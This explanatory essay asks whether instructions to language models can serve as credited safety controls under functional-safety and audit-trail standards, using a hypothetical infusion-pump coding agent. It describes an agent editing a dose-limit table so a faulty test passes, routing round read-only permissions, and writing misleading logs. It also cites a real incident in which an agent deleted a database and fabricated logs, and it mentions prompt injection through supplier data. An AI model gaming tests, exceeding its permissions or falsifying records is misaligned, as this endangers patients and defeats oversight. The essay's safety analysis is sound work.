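# Whether instructions to a language model can count as safety controls in safety-critical software

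## Instructions, enforced restrictions and credited controls

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the programs that run medical pumps, railway signals and chemical plants. Its engineers must show which measures control each danger, and how well. Many developers now use large language models to write and maintain software, and a model can also operate inside a finished product. Developers usually steer a model by giving it rules in ordinary language. Such a rule is a *model-level instruction*, and it takes effect only if the model acts on it. An *enforced restriction* is a limit that software or hardware outside the model imposes, and it holds whatever the model outputs. The dispute is over whether a safety argument may count an instruction among its measures, and how much credit to give it.

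A hypothetical manufacturer of infusion pumps, which deliver fluids to hospital patients at a controlled rate, illustrates the difference. The US regulator's guidance on these devices, FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), lists a drug library, or another mechanism for reducing dose errors, as a key element of pump software. This manufacturer's pump uses a dose-limit table, which gives the highest rate the pump will accept for each drug. Pharmacists have approved every limit, and a record kept with the table shows who changed it, when and why.

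The manufacturer maintains the software with an *agent*, a language model with tools for opening files, editing them and running tests. The project's rules file contains the sentence "never change the approved dose-limit table or the record of changes to it". An engineer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The test sets the pump to deliver a certain drug at 12 millilitres an hour and passes only if the pump starts, but the table caps that drug at 10. The mistake is in the test. However, a single edit to the table, changing the 10 to 12, would also make the test pass.

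### What happens when the rule is text

Before each step, the program that runs the agent combines the manufacturer's rules, the engineer's request, the files opened so far and the results of earlier tool calls into one long input. The program splits this input into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model produces actions in the same way. To write to a file, for example, it outputs the file's name and new content as text in a fixed format, and the program carries out the change.

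The rule is therefore a small part of a long input. Let *r* stand for the rule, *c* for the rest of the input, and *w* for an output that would overwrite the table. The probability of that output is P(*w* | *r*, *c*) with the rule and P(*w* | *c*) without it. The rule works to the extent that it makes the first probability lower than the second. In a good model, the first may be lower by a very large factor, but nothing in the computation fixes it at zero. Because *c* is different for every task, no single probability applies to all of them.

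The rule also reaches the model through the same channel as the data it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts models with databases. A programmer can pass a value to a database so that the database engine never treats it as a command. A model does not separate instructions from data in this way and only predicts the next token. If a supplier's data sheet contained the words "raise this limit to 50", they would enter the same sequence as the manufacturer's rule. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions over instruction-like text in the data, but David C regards this as imposing a distinction on a technology that lacks it. The article is about attackers, but the pump's failing test does not require one.

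In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic describes project rules files as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. The model follows files of more than 200 lines less reliably, and when two instructions conflict, it may follow either. A pump team that had also written "always get every test to pass before finishing" would have created such a conflict without noticing.

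Sometimes the rule is missing from the model's input. Claude Code lets a team attach a rule to particular files, but that rule loads only when the agent opens or edits a matching file with the usual tools. An agent that rewrote the table by running a script might never load the rule. A rule the engineer gave only in conversation can also drop out when the program condenses a long session to save space.

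If the model outputs the forbidden edit despite the rule, no second mechanism checks the edit against the rule. The file-writing tool writes the content it receives to the path it is given. The test then passes, and if the agent also tidies up the record of changes, it removes the trace of the edit.

### What happens when the operating system refuses

Now the manufacturer transfers ownership of the table and the record to a different user account and leaves the agent's account with read-only access. The agent gets the same task, and the model outputs the same edit. The tool tries to open the file for writing, but the operating system checks the account against the file's permissions and refuses, so the table still has a 10 in it. An error message goes back into the model's input, and the agent may then correct the test, report the problem to the engineer or try something else.

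The chance that the agent changes the table is the chance that it attempts the change multiplied by the chance that the barrier fails to stop it. An instruction alone provides no barrier, so the second factor is 1 and the overall chance equals the chance of an attempt. An enforced restriction makes the second factor small, and an engineer can examine that factor without knowing anything about the model, by reading the permissions and trying the write.

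An agent whose account lacks permission to write to a file is unlikely to change it, but may still be able to. The account might have access to an administrator's password, the right to replace the whole folder, or the right to start a build script that runs under a more powerful account. *Enforced immutability* is the stricter condition that neither the model nor anything acting for it can change the file. Engineers can build it in several ways, from separate accounts to read-only storage. A *gate* is another kind of enforced restriction, a program that inspects each action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it before it happens. Anthropic recommends a mechanism of this kind, called a "hook", for any action that a user wants to block regardless of the model's output.

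Even then, the instruction has some use because it lowers the first factor, which means fewer failed attempts and less time lost. It is still an open question whether a safety argument may include that reduction.

### The vocabulary of a safety argument

Engineers in many industries take their terms from IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety systems built from electrical and programmable parts. Medical pumps are governed mainly by their own standards, but the same concepts apply. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats the main definitions and applies them to AI.

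*Functional safety* is the part of overall safety that depends on safety systems and other risk-reducing measures working correctly. It includes the check that compares a nurse's programmed rate with the table, which has to work every time, but not the smooth edges on the pump's casing, which make the pump safer without having to do anything.

That check is a *safety function*, meaning a function intended to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, in respect of a specific hazardous event. Here the event is over-delivery of a drug, and the safe state is a pump that does not start and sounds an alarm. The check depends on a correct table, and FDA lists an incorrect drug library among the software sources of hazard in pumps. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the definition of a safety function explicitly includes non-technical measures as well as hardware and code,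 so consisting of words does not by itself disqualify a measure.

A *systematic failure* follows deterministically from a cause such as a fault in design or procedure, and only a change to the design, the procedure or something similar will remove it. A motor wearing out is a random failure because it happens to one pump at an unpredictable time. A table entry of 12 that should be 10 causes a systematic failure, because every pump with that table will accept the excessive rate every time, even when all its parts work perfectly. An agent's breach of an instruction is harder to classify. It seems systematic because no part has worn out, but it also looks random because the same task may end in a breach on one run and not on the next.

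An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. FDA recommends one for infusion pumps and divides it into claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two. For the invented pump, one claim might be that every unit ships with the limits the pharmacists approved. The manufacturer could argue that the agent cannot write to the table, and offer the permission settings and a log of refused writes as evidence. Or it could argue that the agent was instructed not to write to the table, and offer the rules file as evidence.

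The second argument is much weaker as it stands. In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) object to regulators who would accept the text of a model's instructions as evidence of safety. The text shows what a developer wants the model to do, but its effect varies with phrasing, context and model. A regulator who reads only the text may therefore certify what the developer intended rather than how the model behaves.

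*Credit* is the amount of risk reduction claimed for a measure in a safety argument, and a *credited control* is a measure with such a claim and evidence to support it. The first edition of the process-industry standard IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) already used the term this way, requiring a hazard assessment to describe any credit taken for operational constraints or human intervention.

A control can easily be credited with protection it doesn't provide. *Are Your Credits Worthy?* (Lay, Long and colleagues, 2012), written by staff of the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, describes an accident at a site that unloaded chlorine from railcars. Operators had tested the emergency shutoff valves every day by pushing the button, but nobody had verified that the valves closed. Corrosion products had built up inside them, and when a hose failed, the valves stayed open and a large cloud of chlorine escaped.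 Similarly, a pump team that confirms each morning that its rule is still in the rules file has not verified that the model follows the rule.

### Putting a number on credit

The natural metric for a protective measure that has to act only occasionally is its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when it is needed. The inverse of this probability is the risk reduction factor. A measure that fails once in 50 demands cuts the frequency of the harmful event by a factor of 50.

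IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) by how reliable they must be. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) sets out the reliability band for each level. For functions that face no more than one demand a year, such as a home smoke alarm, the standard uses the probability that the function fails when needed. For functions that face more frequent demands or work continuously, it uses the number of dangerous failures per hour.

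| Level | Probability of failure on demand (at most one demand a year) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 | 0.000001 to below 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 | 0.0000001 to below 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 0.00000001 to below 0.0000001 |
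| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 0.000000001 to below 0.00000001 |

Suppose that on any one pump a nurse enters a dangerous rate once every two years, and that the dose check fails one time in 50, which is within SIL 1. Each pump then over-delivers about once in 100 years. A hospital with 100 such pumps should expect one case a year. (On a ward where nurses mistype more often than once a year per pump, the hourly column would apply.)

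The instruction cannot be treated in the same way, because the SIL belongs to the dose check inside the pump, and the rule only protects the check's table while people and agents work on the software. If the agent broke the rule in one of every 50 tasks that gave it a reason to, the figure would be 0.02, which also falls in the SIL 1 band, but that would not give the rule a SIL. IEC also notes that many systematic causes of failure can only be assessed qualitatively, so a good failure rate alone never establishes a SIL.

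A closer parallel is the same standard's treatment of the control system that runs a chemical plant from day to day. If engineers have not built that system to a functional-safety standard, they may claim only that it reduces risk by a factor of less than 10, which is below SIL 1. One reason for caution, IEC adds, is that part of the control system may start the dangerous event. The pump's agent is in the same position, because the model that is supposed to follow the rule is also the one whose edit would break it.

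### Models that build the product and models inside it

The coding agent can affect patients only indirectly, through the pump software it edits. Its edit goes through review, testing and a release process before it reaches a working pump, and any of these steps may catch the incorrect 12. If none does, every pump that receives the update will have the error.

A later version of the pump might contain a model that reads the patient's monitor and adjusts the infusion rate, with an instruction never to exceed the limits in the table. If the model broke that instruction, the excessive rate would affect one patient, perhaps within seconds, and nobody would review it first.

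For a development tool, an assessor asks what errors it can introduce and whether later steps would find them, while for a model in the running product, the assessor asks whether the product stays safe when the model gets something wrong. The Bureau of Indian Standards text accordingly puts these two uses in separate classes in its example scheme. Usage level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, and level B covers AI that developers use only while building one. Level C covers AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often a safety system has to act. Level D covers AI that has no effect on the safety function because its behaviour is sufficiently segregated and controlled, for example by a sandbox, a closed environment that a program cannot reach out of.

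### Three views

On the no-credit view, a safety argument may claim risk reduction only for mechanisms outside the model. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) is close to this view. On the limited-credit view, an instruction to a model is like a written procedure for staff and can earn the same modest credit, though Lay and colleagues rank procedural measures as the least effective kind. On the measured-reliability view, an instruction earns as much credit as tests of the model's behaviour will support. This builds on Neumann and colleagues' call for evidence of how reliably a prompt produces the behaviour it describes.

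Much of the disagreement is about whether a model's failure to follow an instruction is a systematic failure, which has no meaningful rate, or an event whose frequency one can estimate. Even if there is a rate, it may not hold for the next task or the next version of the model. The comparison with staff depends on whether a model resembles a trained operator in the ways that justify crediting a procedure as a control. Independence is also in question, because the model that creates the hazard is the same one that must follow the instruction. Some rules also cannot be turned into enforced restrictions. File permissions can protect the dose-limit table, but they cannot make an agent tell a pharmacist that one of the approved limits looks wrong for a child.

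## How functional-safety standards class an instruction to a model

No functional-safety standard appears to have a category for system prompts or project rules files. The few that mention language models treat them as tools or components and have no separate rules for the text a developer gives the model. An assessor therefore has to classify an instruction using categories written for guards, warnings, software modules and compilers.

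The nearest thing to an exception is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, which suggests "value specification" as one way to keep a system's behaviour in line with what people intend. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) interpret this as including system prompts or instructions. They give prompts no credit as safety controls, however, because they regard them as untested in safety-critical domains until someone tests them in context. They also repeat other researchers' comparison of such guardrails to a fox guarding the henhouse.

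### The pump in the TR 5469 table

The derivation can start from ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, because the report is not tied to one industry. It gives guidance but sets no requirements. According to TR 5469, mature functional-safety standards do not yet cover AI, and some forbid it.

TR 5469 adopts IEC 61508's order of priority for reducing risk. Engineers should start with inherently safe design, then add guards and protective devices, and rely on information for end users last. A pump whose motor is too weak to deliver a harmful rate is an example of inherently safe design. The dose check is a protective device, and a warning label is information for end users.

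The rule "never change the approved dose-limit table" counts as information by elimination, although its reader is a model and not an end user. It is not safe design, because the agent can still change the table, and it is not a guard, because nothing stops the edit once the model outputs it. TR 5469 deals only with protective devices and offers no method for AI in safe design or information, so a manufacturer who classes the rule as information can't use TR 5469 to assess it.

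If a manufacturer insisted that the rule is a protective device, the model that carries out the rule would be part of that device, and the manufacturer would have to classify the model. The example classification scheme in TR 5469 combines usage levels A to D with a second axis, the class of the technology.

Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III covers AI for which no such methods are known. A single product can contain components of different classes. The ordinary software libraries beneath a neural network may be Class I, while the deep-learning model itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

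A general-purpose language model that the pump manufacturer rents from another company looks like Class III. The manufacturer would need methods for showing that the model has the right properties, but as Feakins and colleagues point out, a company in this position controls neither the training data nor the training decisions. The class depends on what methods engineers have, so better methods could move the same model into Class II.

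The table below shows the classes against the usage levels, with levels A and B each split in two, and gives a pump example for each level.

| Usage level | Pump example | If the model is Class II | If the model is Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: inside the safety system, automated decisions possible | The running model alone keeps the infusion rate within the limits | Extra requirements apply | No adequate methods known |
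| A2: inside the safety system, no automated decisions | A model diagnoses faults in the dose check for a technician | Extra requirements apply | No adequate methods known |
| B1: used only in development, automated decisions possible in the resulting function | The agent edits the dose-check software | Extra requirements apply | No adequate methods known |
| B2: used only in development, no automated decisions in the resulting function | The agent edits a screen that shows the limit to a nurse | Extra requirements apply | No adequate methods known |
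| C: outside the safety function, with indirect influence on it | The running model chooses the rate, and a separate dose check can refuse it | Extra requirements apply | No adequate methods known |
| D: no effect on the safety function | A model drafts shift notes on a separate processor | Existing risk-reduction concepts apply | Existing risk-reduction concepts apply |

The agent's classification is somewhat debatable because TR 5469 words the difference between B1 and B2 loosely. B1 seems right for the dose-check software, since the finished check decides by itself whether the pump may start.

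Neither axis depends on the wording of a prompt. The manufacturer could add the rule, delete it or write it in capital letters, and the agent would stay at B1. A change to the architecture can change the classification. The agent is at A1 if the running model is the only thing that keeps the rate within limits, and it moves to C once engineers put an independent dose check between the model and the motor.

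### When an instruction fits Level C

A note to Level C extends it to AI techniques that clearly provide additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the level of acceptable risk. A useful instruction fits this description quite well, provided that the rest of the safety argument does not depend on it.

Suppose the pump's model, with no instruction about limits, would order a dangerous rate once every two years, and the manufacturer can tolerate one over-delivery per pump in 1,000 years. The pump then needs a risk reduction factor of 500. A separate dose check that fails one time in 50 provides a factor of 50, which leaves a factor of 10 to find. The manufacturer could claim that the instruction provides it by preventing nine out of ten dangerous orders. Reaching the acceptable level of risk would then depend on the instruction, so Level C would no longer fit.

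Alternatively, the manufacturer could improve the dose check until it fails only one time in 500. The argument would then not depend on the instruction, because the pump would meet its target even if the model ignored it. Any dangerous orders the instruction prevented would reduce the risk further.

The same test applies to the coding agent. The rule is critical unless a release step compares the table in every new version with the copy the pharmacists signed. With that step, the manufacturer can delete the rule from the rules file and still argue that each pump ships with the approved limits.

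The word "clearly" implies some evidence that the instruction has an effect, which the text of the rule cannot provide. The table also has no adequate methods for Class III at Level C. This is hard to reconcile with the note, because it is odd to ask for proof of sufficient risk reduction from something whose failure does not matter. Based on the note, an assessor could reasonably accept the instruction as an extra, but counting it towards the factor of 500 would be much harder to justify.

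### Why Level D needs segregation

Level D is the only level open to all three classes, so it appeals to anyone who wants to use a language model near safety-critical software. It requires "sufficient segregation and behaviour control", which a sandbox or a hypervisor (a program that runs several systems on one machine and keeps them apart) can provide.

An instruction alone does not meet the definition, even if it counts as a form of behaviour control, because the definition also requires segregation, and the two together must leave the AI with no impact at all. An agent with permission to write to the table can affect the dose check, even if it never does.

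Read-only access to the table is not enough to put the pump agent at Level D, because the agent can still edit the software that reads the table. It could make the failing test pass by pointing the dose check at a copy of the table in which the 10 has been changed to 12. The manufacturer would have to treat the agent as segregated from the table but still at B1 for the dose-check code, and would need a check on the whole path from the approved limits to the running pump.

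TR 5469 describes a supervision function, sometimes called a safety cage, for a model that cannot be segregated because it has to control something. A conventional program works out the acceptable range and limits the AI's output to it. Developers may also build a monitor out of AI, but they then have to consider how independent it is of the system it monitors, and an instruction to that system's own network has no such independence.

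### Objections to TR 5469

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that TR 5469 pictures AI systems too narrowly. In that picture, one part holds the knowledge, like an oracle, and fairly ordinary software consults it and produces something like a prediction. The ordinary software contains little knowledge of the system's goals, so engineers can often check it under IEC 61508.

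Ladkin compares this with adaptive flight control. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network meant to let the pilot fly normally even after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. In such a system, the network sends commands to the actuators. All the knowledge of what the aircraft should do is in the controller, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. Ladkin finds it implausible that existing methods could establish the integrity of such a component, and concludes that TR 5469 does not fit adaptive control.

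Ladkin also complains that the document never defines "model" or "algorithm". The text that India adopted does define "AI model", and it describes the architecture in somewhat different words, but it still doesn't define "algorithm".

Ladkin's article explicitly excludes language models, but its conclusion about where protection belongs also applies to a model that reads a patient's monitor and sets an infusion rate. Such a model is set up much like the flight controller. Any safety function has to come between the controller and the actuators, so in the pump the dose check belongs between the model and the motor. An instruction enters on the model's input side, along with the sensor readings.

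KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, objected to the draft for a different reason. Its *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* criticises the classification for ignoring the actual risk from the whole system and its application. A pump that delivers salt solution and one that delivers a powerful opioid get the same entry in the table. The scheme can therefore show what kind of measure an instruction is, but a manufacturer still needs a separate risk analysis to find out how much safety depends on that instruction.

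### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC is replacing the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists the new edition as still in development and gives 13 November 2026 as the date voting on Part 1 closed. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The scope of Part 1 now addresses AI as a class of software technology, but IEC has added few requirements for it and mostly refers readers to guidance elsewhere. Under the 2025 draft, which BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment, the standard applies to Class I software. It also applies to Class II software in combination with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that is to build on TR 5469. The draft scope of Part 1 does not extend the standard to Class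 III software, although a note allows safety integrity levels for the hardware that runs it. BSI's text of the draft scope of Part 3, on software, contains a garbled sentence that mentions all three classes, so how Part 3 treats them will depend on the final wording.

If the final text follows the draft of Part 1, a pump manufacturer could give the processor a SIL but would have no way to get one for a Class III model running on it. The draft also requires the hazard analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions, which for a model would include a sentence planted in a supplier's data sheet.

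TS 22440 is at an earlier stage. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, and no later step has been announced. According to BSI, the scope of TS 22440 includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions, so it should cover coding agents as well as models in running products.

Ladkin (2025) reports in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that none of the people Ladkin knows who are working on the third edition of IEC 61508 can see a way for a deep neural network to meet the standard's software requirements. Many of them are instead writing TS 22440, which is to set out how developers may use *encapsulated* networks in critical systems. One engineer's account of colleagues' opinions is limited evidence, but it agrees with the draft scope. The committees are looking for ways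 to contain a network inside a system that engineers can analyse, and an instruction to the network does not contain it.

### Freedom from interference

Functional-safety standards that contain little about AI have long covered untrusted software running beside safety-critical software. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, calls the required property *freedom from interference*. Its definition, quoted in *A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017), is the absence of cascading failures that could lead to the violation of a safety requirement, where a cascading failure is one in which the failure of one element causes another element of the same product to fail.

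Engineers usually divide the problem into separation in space and separation in time. *Classic and Adaptive AUTOSAR in MILS terms*, which discusses a common software architecture for cars, describes how ISO 26262 makes this division. Separation in space relies on partitioned memory and a privileged processor mode, and separation in time means that one element cannot delay another by blocking it or taking its share of execution time. *Memory Partitioning in AUTOSAR Compliant Functional Safety Projects* (2021) states that memory separation is meant to prevent software with no safety rating from corrupting or unintentionally modifying safety-critical data, which is almost exactly the pump rule.

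IEC 61508-3 has an annex on the same subject, and IEC's 2025 draft of the new edition keeps it, with sections on spatial and temporal independence. In an exchange about the standard, *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, Ladkin (2013) agreed with another engineer, Gerry Creech, that the analysis must show that *no* failure of the non-safety software could affect the safety software.

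Suppose the program that runs the model shares a processor and memory with the pump's dose check. The manufacturer would have to show that the model's program cannot write to the memory holding the dose-limit table. Suitable evidence would include the settings of the memory-protection hardware and tests in which engineers make the program attempt forbidden writes and confirm that the processor blocks them. For separation in time, the evidence would be a schedule that guarantees the dose check processor time, and tests showing that the check still runs when the model's program hangs.

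Suppose a manufacturer offers the instruction "never change the dose-limit table" as a safety control. The safety analysis assumes that the model's program has failed, and ignoring an instruction is one of the most obvious ways for a language model to fail. The instruction describes only what happens when the program works as intended, so it gives no information about the failure being analysed.

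Response time is also hard to control with an instruction. Feakins and colleagues tested four models in an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken commands into vehicle actions. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took up to 105 seconds from speech to action. Newer models may well be faster, but if a dose check had to wait for a model's reply, telling the model to answer promptly would not guarantee that the reply came in time. The experiment also found failures that a rule about limits would not address, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo refusing to help when a driver said "Stop here please". Feakins and colleagues tested only 30 commands per model, and they present the failures as proof that such failures can occur, not as estimates of how often they do.

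Memory protection can also fail. *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* lists hypervisors, memory partitioning and health monitoring among the available mechanisms, but also reports real-time problems in live projects that existing mechanisms do not solve. If no barrier is perfect, an instruction might seem to be just a weaker one.

The difference lies in how the failures combine. ISO 26262 defines *dependent failures* as failures whose joint probability is not the product of their separate probabilities. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes the analysis of these failures as a search for single events or causes that could bypass or invalidate the required independence. Suppose that the model tries to write to the table in one task out of 50, despite the instruction, and that the memory protection fails independently one time in 1,000. The table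 then changes in one task out of 50,000. The model's attempt and the instruction's failure, however, are the same event, with a probability of one in 50. Treating the instruction as a second barrier and multiplying one in 50 by one in 50 to get one in 2,500 would count that event twice.

This test does not strictly apply to the coding agent, because the agent is not an element of the finished pump. Its errors enter the product during development, and standards address that risk through their rules for tools.

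### Partitioning and tool qualification in aviation

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, grades software from Level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, whose failure has no effect on safety. When programs of different levels share a computer, the developer can build all of them to the highest level or keep them apart by *partitioning*. A partitioned program must not be able to contaminate another program's code, data, inputs or outputs, and it may use the shared processor only during its scheduled time. Any software that provides the partitioning must meet at least the level of the most critical partitioned program.

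The last of these requirements is hard for an instruction to meet. A flight computer might hold a table of the largest safe rudder angle at each airspeed, which is Level A data, and also run a maintenance assistant based on a language model, with a rule never to alter the table. If that rule is what protects the table, the assistant's model is the partitioning software, and the developer has to build it to Level A. That involves tracing the code to requirements and testing every decision in it, including the separate effect of each condition. Engineers can do this for a small operating-system kernel that controls access to memory, but a trained network's behaviour is in its weights, which contain no written decisions to trace or test this way.

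Under DO-178C, the developer must qualify the coding agent as a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output as the standard specifies. A companion document, DO-330, describes how to do this. An agent that edits airborne software or its data can insert an error into the product, which puts it in the most demanding category of tool. For Level A software, it would need tool qualification level 1, the strictest of five, which takes work comparable to that for the airborne software itself.

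The developer of the rudder table therefore has two options. The first is to have people or qualified tools verify everything the agent produces, comparing the table with the approved one before each release. The agent then needs no qualification, and the safety argument depends on the comparison. The second is to qualify the agent. This starts with a document of operational requirements, which could well include "the agent shall not modify the approved table", and continues with evidence that the agent meets each requirement. The rule states what the developer has to prove, but copying it into the model's prompt does not prove it.

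Other industries follow a similar logic. In the 2025 draft of the software part of IEC 61508, a mandatory annex on confidence in offline support tools requires developers to classify each tool by how they use it. The accompanying draft of definitions calls verification of a tool's output direct if it relies on no other software tool, and indirect if it relies on one. A pharmacist who reads the released dose limits against a signed sheet is verifying them directly. If the pharmacist uses a script to compare two files instead, the verification is indirect, and someone then has to ask whether the agent could have edited the script.

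In 2025, Ladkin's quick answer to whether code from a language model can satisfy DO-178C, ISO 26262 or IEC 61508 was "no". Ladkin pointed to more than 50 documentation requirements in the software part of IEC 61508 alone, and doubted that any human would believe a model's assurance that it had met them all.

The railway industry has since become more accommodating. iTeh's *Railway Applications* presents a draft amendment of April 2026 to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. The draft names language models as a means of generating code, test cases and documentation. Under the draft, developers may use AI in all three of the standard's classes of support tool, including T3, which covers tools whose output can end up in the product. However, the amendment neither adds nor relaxes any technical requirements, so a developer who uses a T3 tool still needs evidence that its output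 is correct or that later steps will detect any errors.

The draft does add that developers whose tools depend on evolving models or cloud services should record model and data set versions and consider how to reproduce results years later, for instance by keeping local copies. This matters for any evidence about an instruction. If the pump manufacturer shows in March that its agent respects the rule, and the supplier replaces the model in April, the March results apply to a tool the manufacturer no longer uses. The table's read-only settings work the same way with both models.

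### Information for safety in medical devices

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, applies to infusion pumps and ranks risk controls in nearly the same order as TR 5469. Manufacturers should prefer inherently safe design and manufacture, followed by protective measures in the device or the manufacturing process. *Information for safety*, such as warnings and instructions for use, comes last, along with user training where appropriate.

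The pump rule resembles information for safety more than anything else on the list, because it is text that reduces risk only if its reader acts on it. The resemblance is loose, since ISO 14971 was written with nurses, patients and technicians in mind. The comparison with written procedures considers whether a model is enough like them. If the rule does count as information for safety, the manufacturer would have to verify that it is in place and that it is effective.

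The rules file establishes only the first point. For a warning on a pump's screen, evidence of effectiveness typically comes from usability tests, in which nurses work through realistic tasks while observers record whether they notice the warning and follow it. A comparable test for the agent would give it realistic programming tasks, including the failing test that might lead it to change the 10 to a 12, and record every breach. ISO 14971 is more open to an instruction than the rules on interference or partitioning are, because it allows a measure that works by persuading its reader, as long as the manufacturer can show that the reader usually complies.

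The order of priority still counts against using the rule by itself. A manufacturer is supposed to use a lower-priority option only when the higher-priority ones cannot reduce the risk enough. Transferring the dose-limit table to another user account takes a few minutes, so the manufacturer would struggle to justify to an auditor why it relied only on a sentence in a rules file.

Whether information for safety counts as risk reduction can depend on which edition of ISO 14971 applies. Under an annex to the 2012 European edition, which compared the standard with EU law on medical devices, manufacturers were not to attribute any additional risk reduction to information given to users. Until the next European edition dropped that restriction several years later, the same warning on a pump could count as risk reduction under the international text but not under the European one.

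## How audit-trail rules class an instruction to a model

The pump manufacturer's rule covers both the dose-limit table and the record of changes to it. Functional-safety standards deal mainly with the table. Regulators of medicines, medical devices and financial firms have their own rules for the record, which give less scope than ISO 14971 for relying on an instruction to a model. A warning on a pump is useful if most nurses heed it, but a record that is complete and unaltered only most of the time is much less useful, because an investigator cannot tell which entries to trust.

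### Why an agent should not keep its own record

An *audit trail* is a record of who changed what and when, made independently of the person or program whose actions it records. It lets someone who was not there reconstruct events. The Danish Medicines Agency (2024) quotes a European guideline on clinical trials under which ordinary users should not be able to deactivate the trail.

Suppose a patient receives too much of a drug, and investigators find a limit of 12 in the pump's table. They need to know who or what entered the 12, when, what the limit was before, and whether a pharmacist approved the change. They also need to be sure that nobody has left out an entry or altered one since.

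If the agent writes the record, a single error can corrupt both the table and the record. An agent that treated the faulty test as the correct specification would change the 10 to 12 and might then log "corrected limit to match specification". That entry would repeat the mistake instead of exposing it, without any intent to deceive. In a more dramatic incident that Ng and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a database during a code freeze and generated 4,000 fake users and false logs.

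### The wording of the rules

Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets FDA's conditions for electronic records that its other regulations require companies to keep. Paragraph (e) of eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails to independently record" when operators make entries or take actions that create, modify or delete records. A change must not obscure earlier information. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record and make it available to FDA.

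Part 11 requires audit trails to record operators' actions "independently". A log written by a language model is literally computer-generated, and the model can time-stamp every line. But if the model is the operator, its log is not independent of the operator. FDA has acknowledged concerns that some interpretations of Part 11, including its audit-trail requirements, would raise costs and discourage innovation without much benefit to public health. Those concerns are a reason to limit which records need a trail, but they don't justify letting an operator write the trail.

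The European Union's equivalent for medicines factories is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), which is part of the rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) and is still in force. It does not govern infusion pumps, but it shows how another regulator approaches the same problem. It says only that "consideration should be given, based on a risk assessment" to building in a system-generated record of all relevant changes and deletions. Manufacturers should document the reason for each change and review the trail regularly. The text has no explicit clause on who may edit the trail.

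The July 2025 draft revision of *Annex 11* from PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme of medicines inspectorates, is much stricter. It requires a system to log users' manual actions automatically. When a user changes a value, the trail has to record immediately who made the change, the old and new values, and the time. The system should also prompt the user for a reason. The trail should be "enabled and locked at all times", and no user should be able to edit its data.

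Only a system administrator who takes no part in GMP work may change the audit trail's settings or switch it off, and the system must log the intervention. The draft also allows alternative practices that a company has proved give at least the same level of control. A manufacturer could try to justify an instruction this way, but would have to show that asking an agent not to edit the trail protects it at least as well as locking it.

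The draft was evidently written for human users, and an agent's edits are not obviously "manual". The ban on shared accounts with write access is more helpful, because it means the agent needs its own account. If the agent worked under an engineer's account, the trail would name the engineer as the author of the agent's edits.

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once required broker-dealers that kept electronic records to store them only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many". The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that the SEC added an alternative so that firms could use their ordinary business systems. The alternative took effect in January 2023.

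The current text in eCFR lets firms either use the non-rewriteable format or keep a complete time-stamped audit trail of every modification and deletion, including the identity of the individual responsible if applicable. The trail must allow the original record to be re-created. A firm that uses the non-rewriteable format must still have an audit system to account for who enters records and who changes them.

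Pharmacists will need to revise the dose-limit table, and none of these rules requires it to be unchangeable. Both Part 11 and the draft Annex 11 assume that records change, but the draft requires an audit trail that its users cannot alter.

### "Log every change" and "never edit the log"

Suppose the manufacturer replaces its rule about the record with two more specific ones, "log every change" and "never edit the log". The agent must add an entry to a text file each time it edits something and leave existing entries alone.

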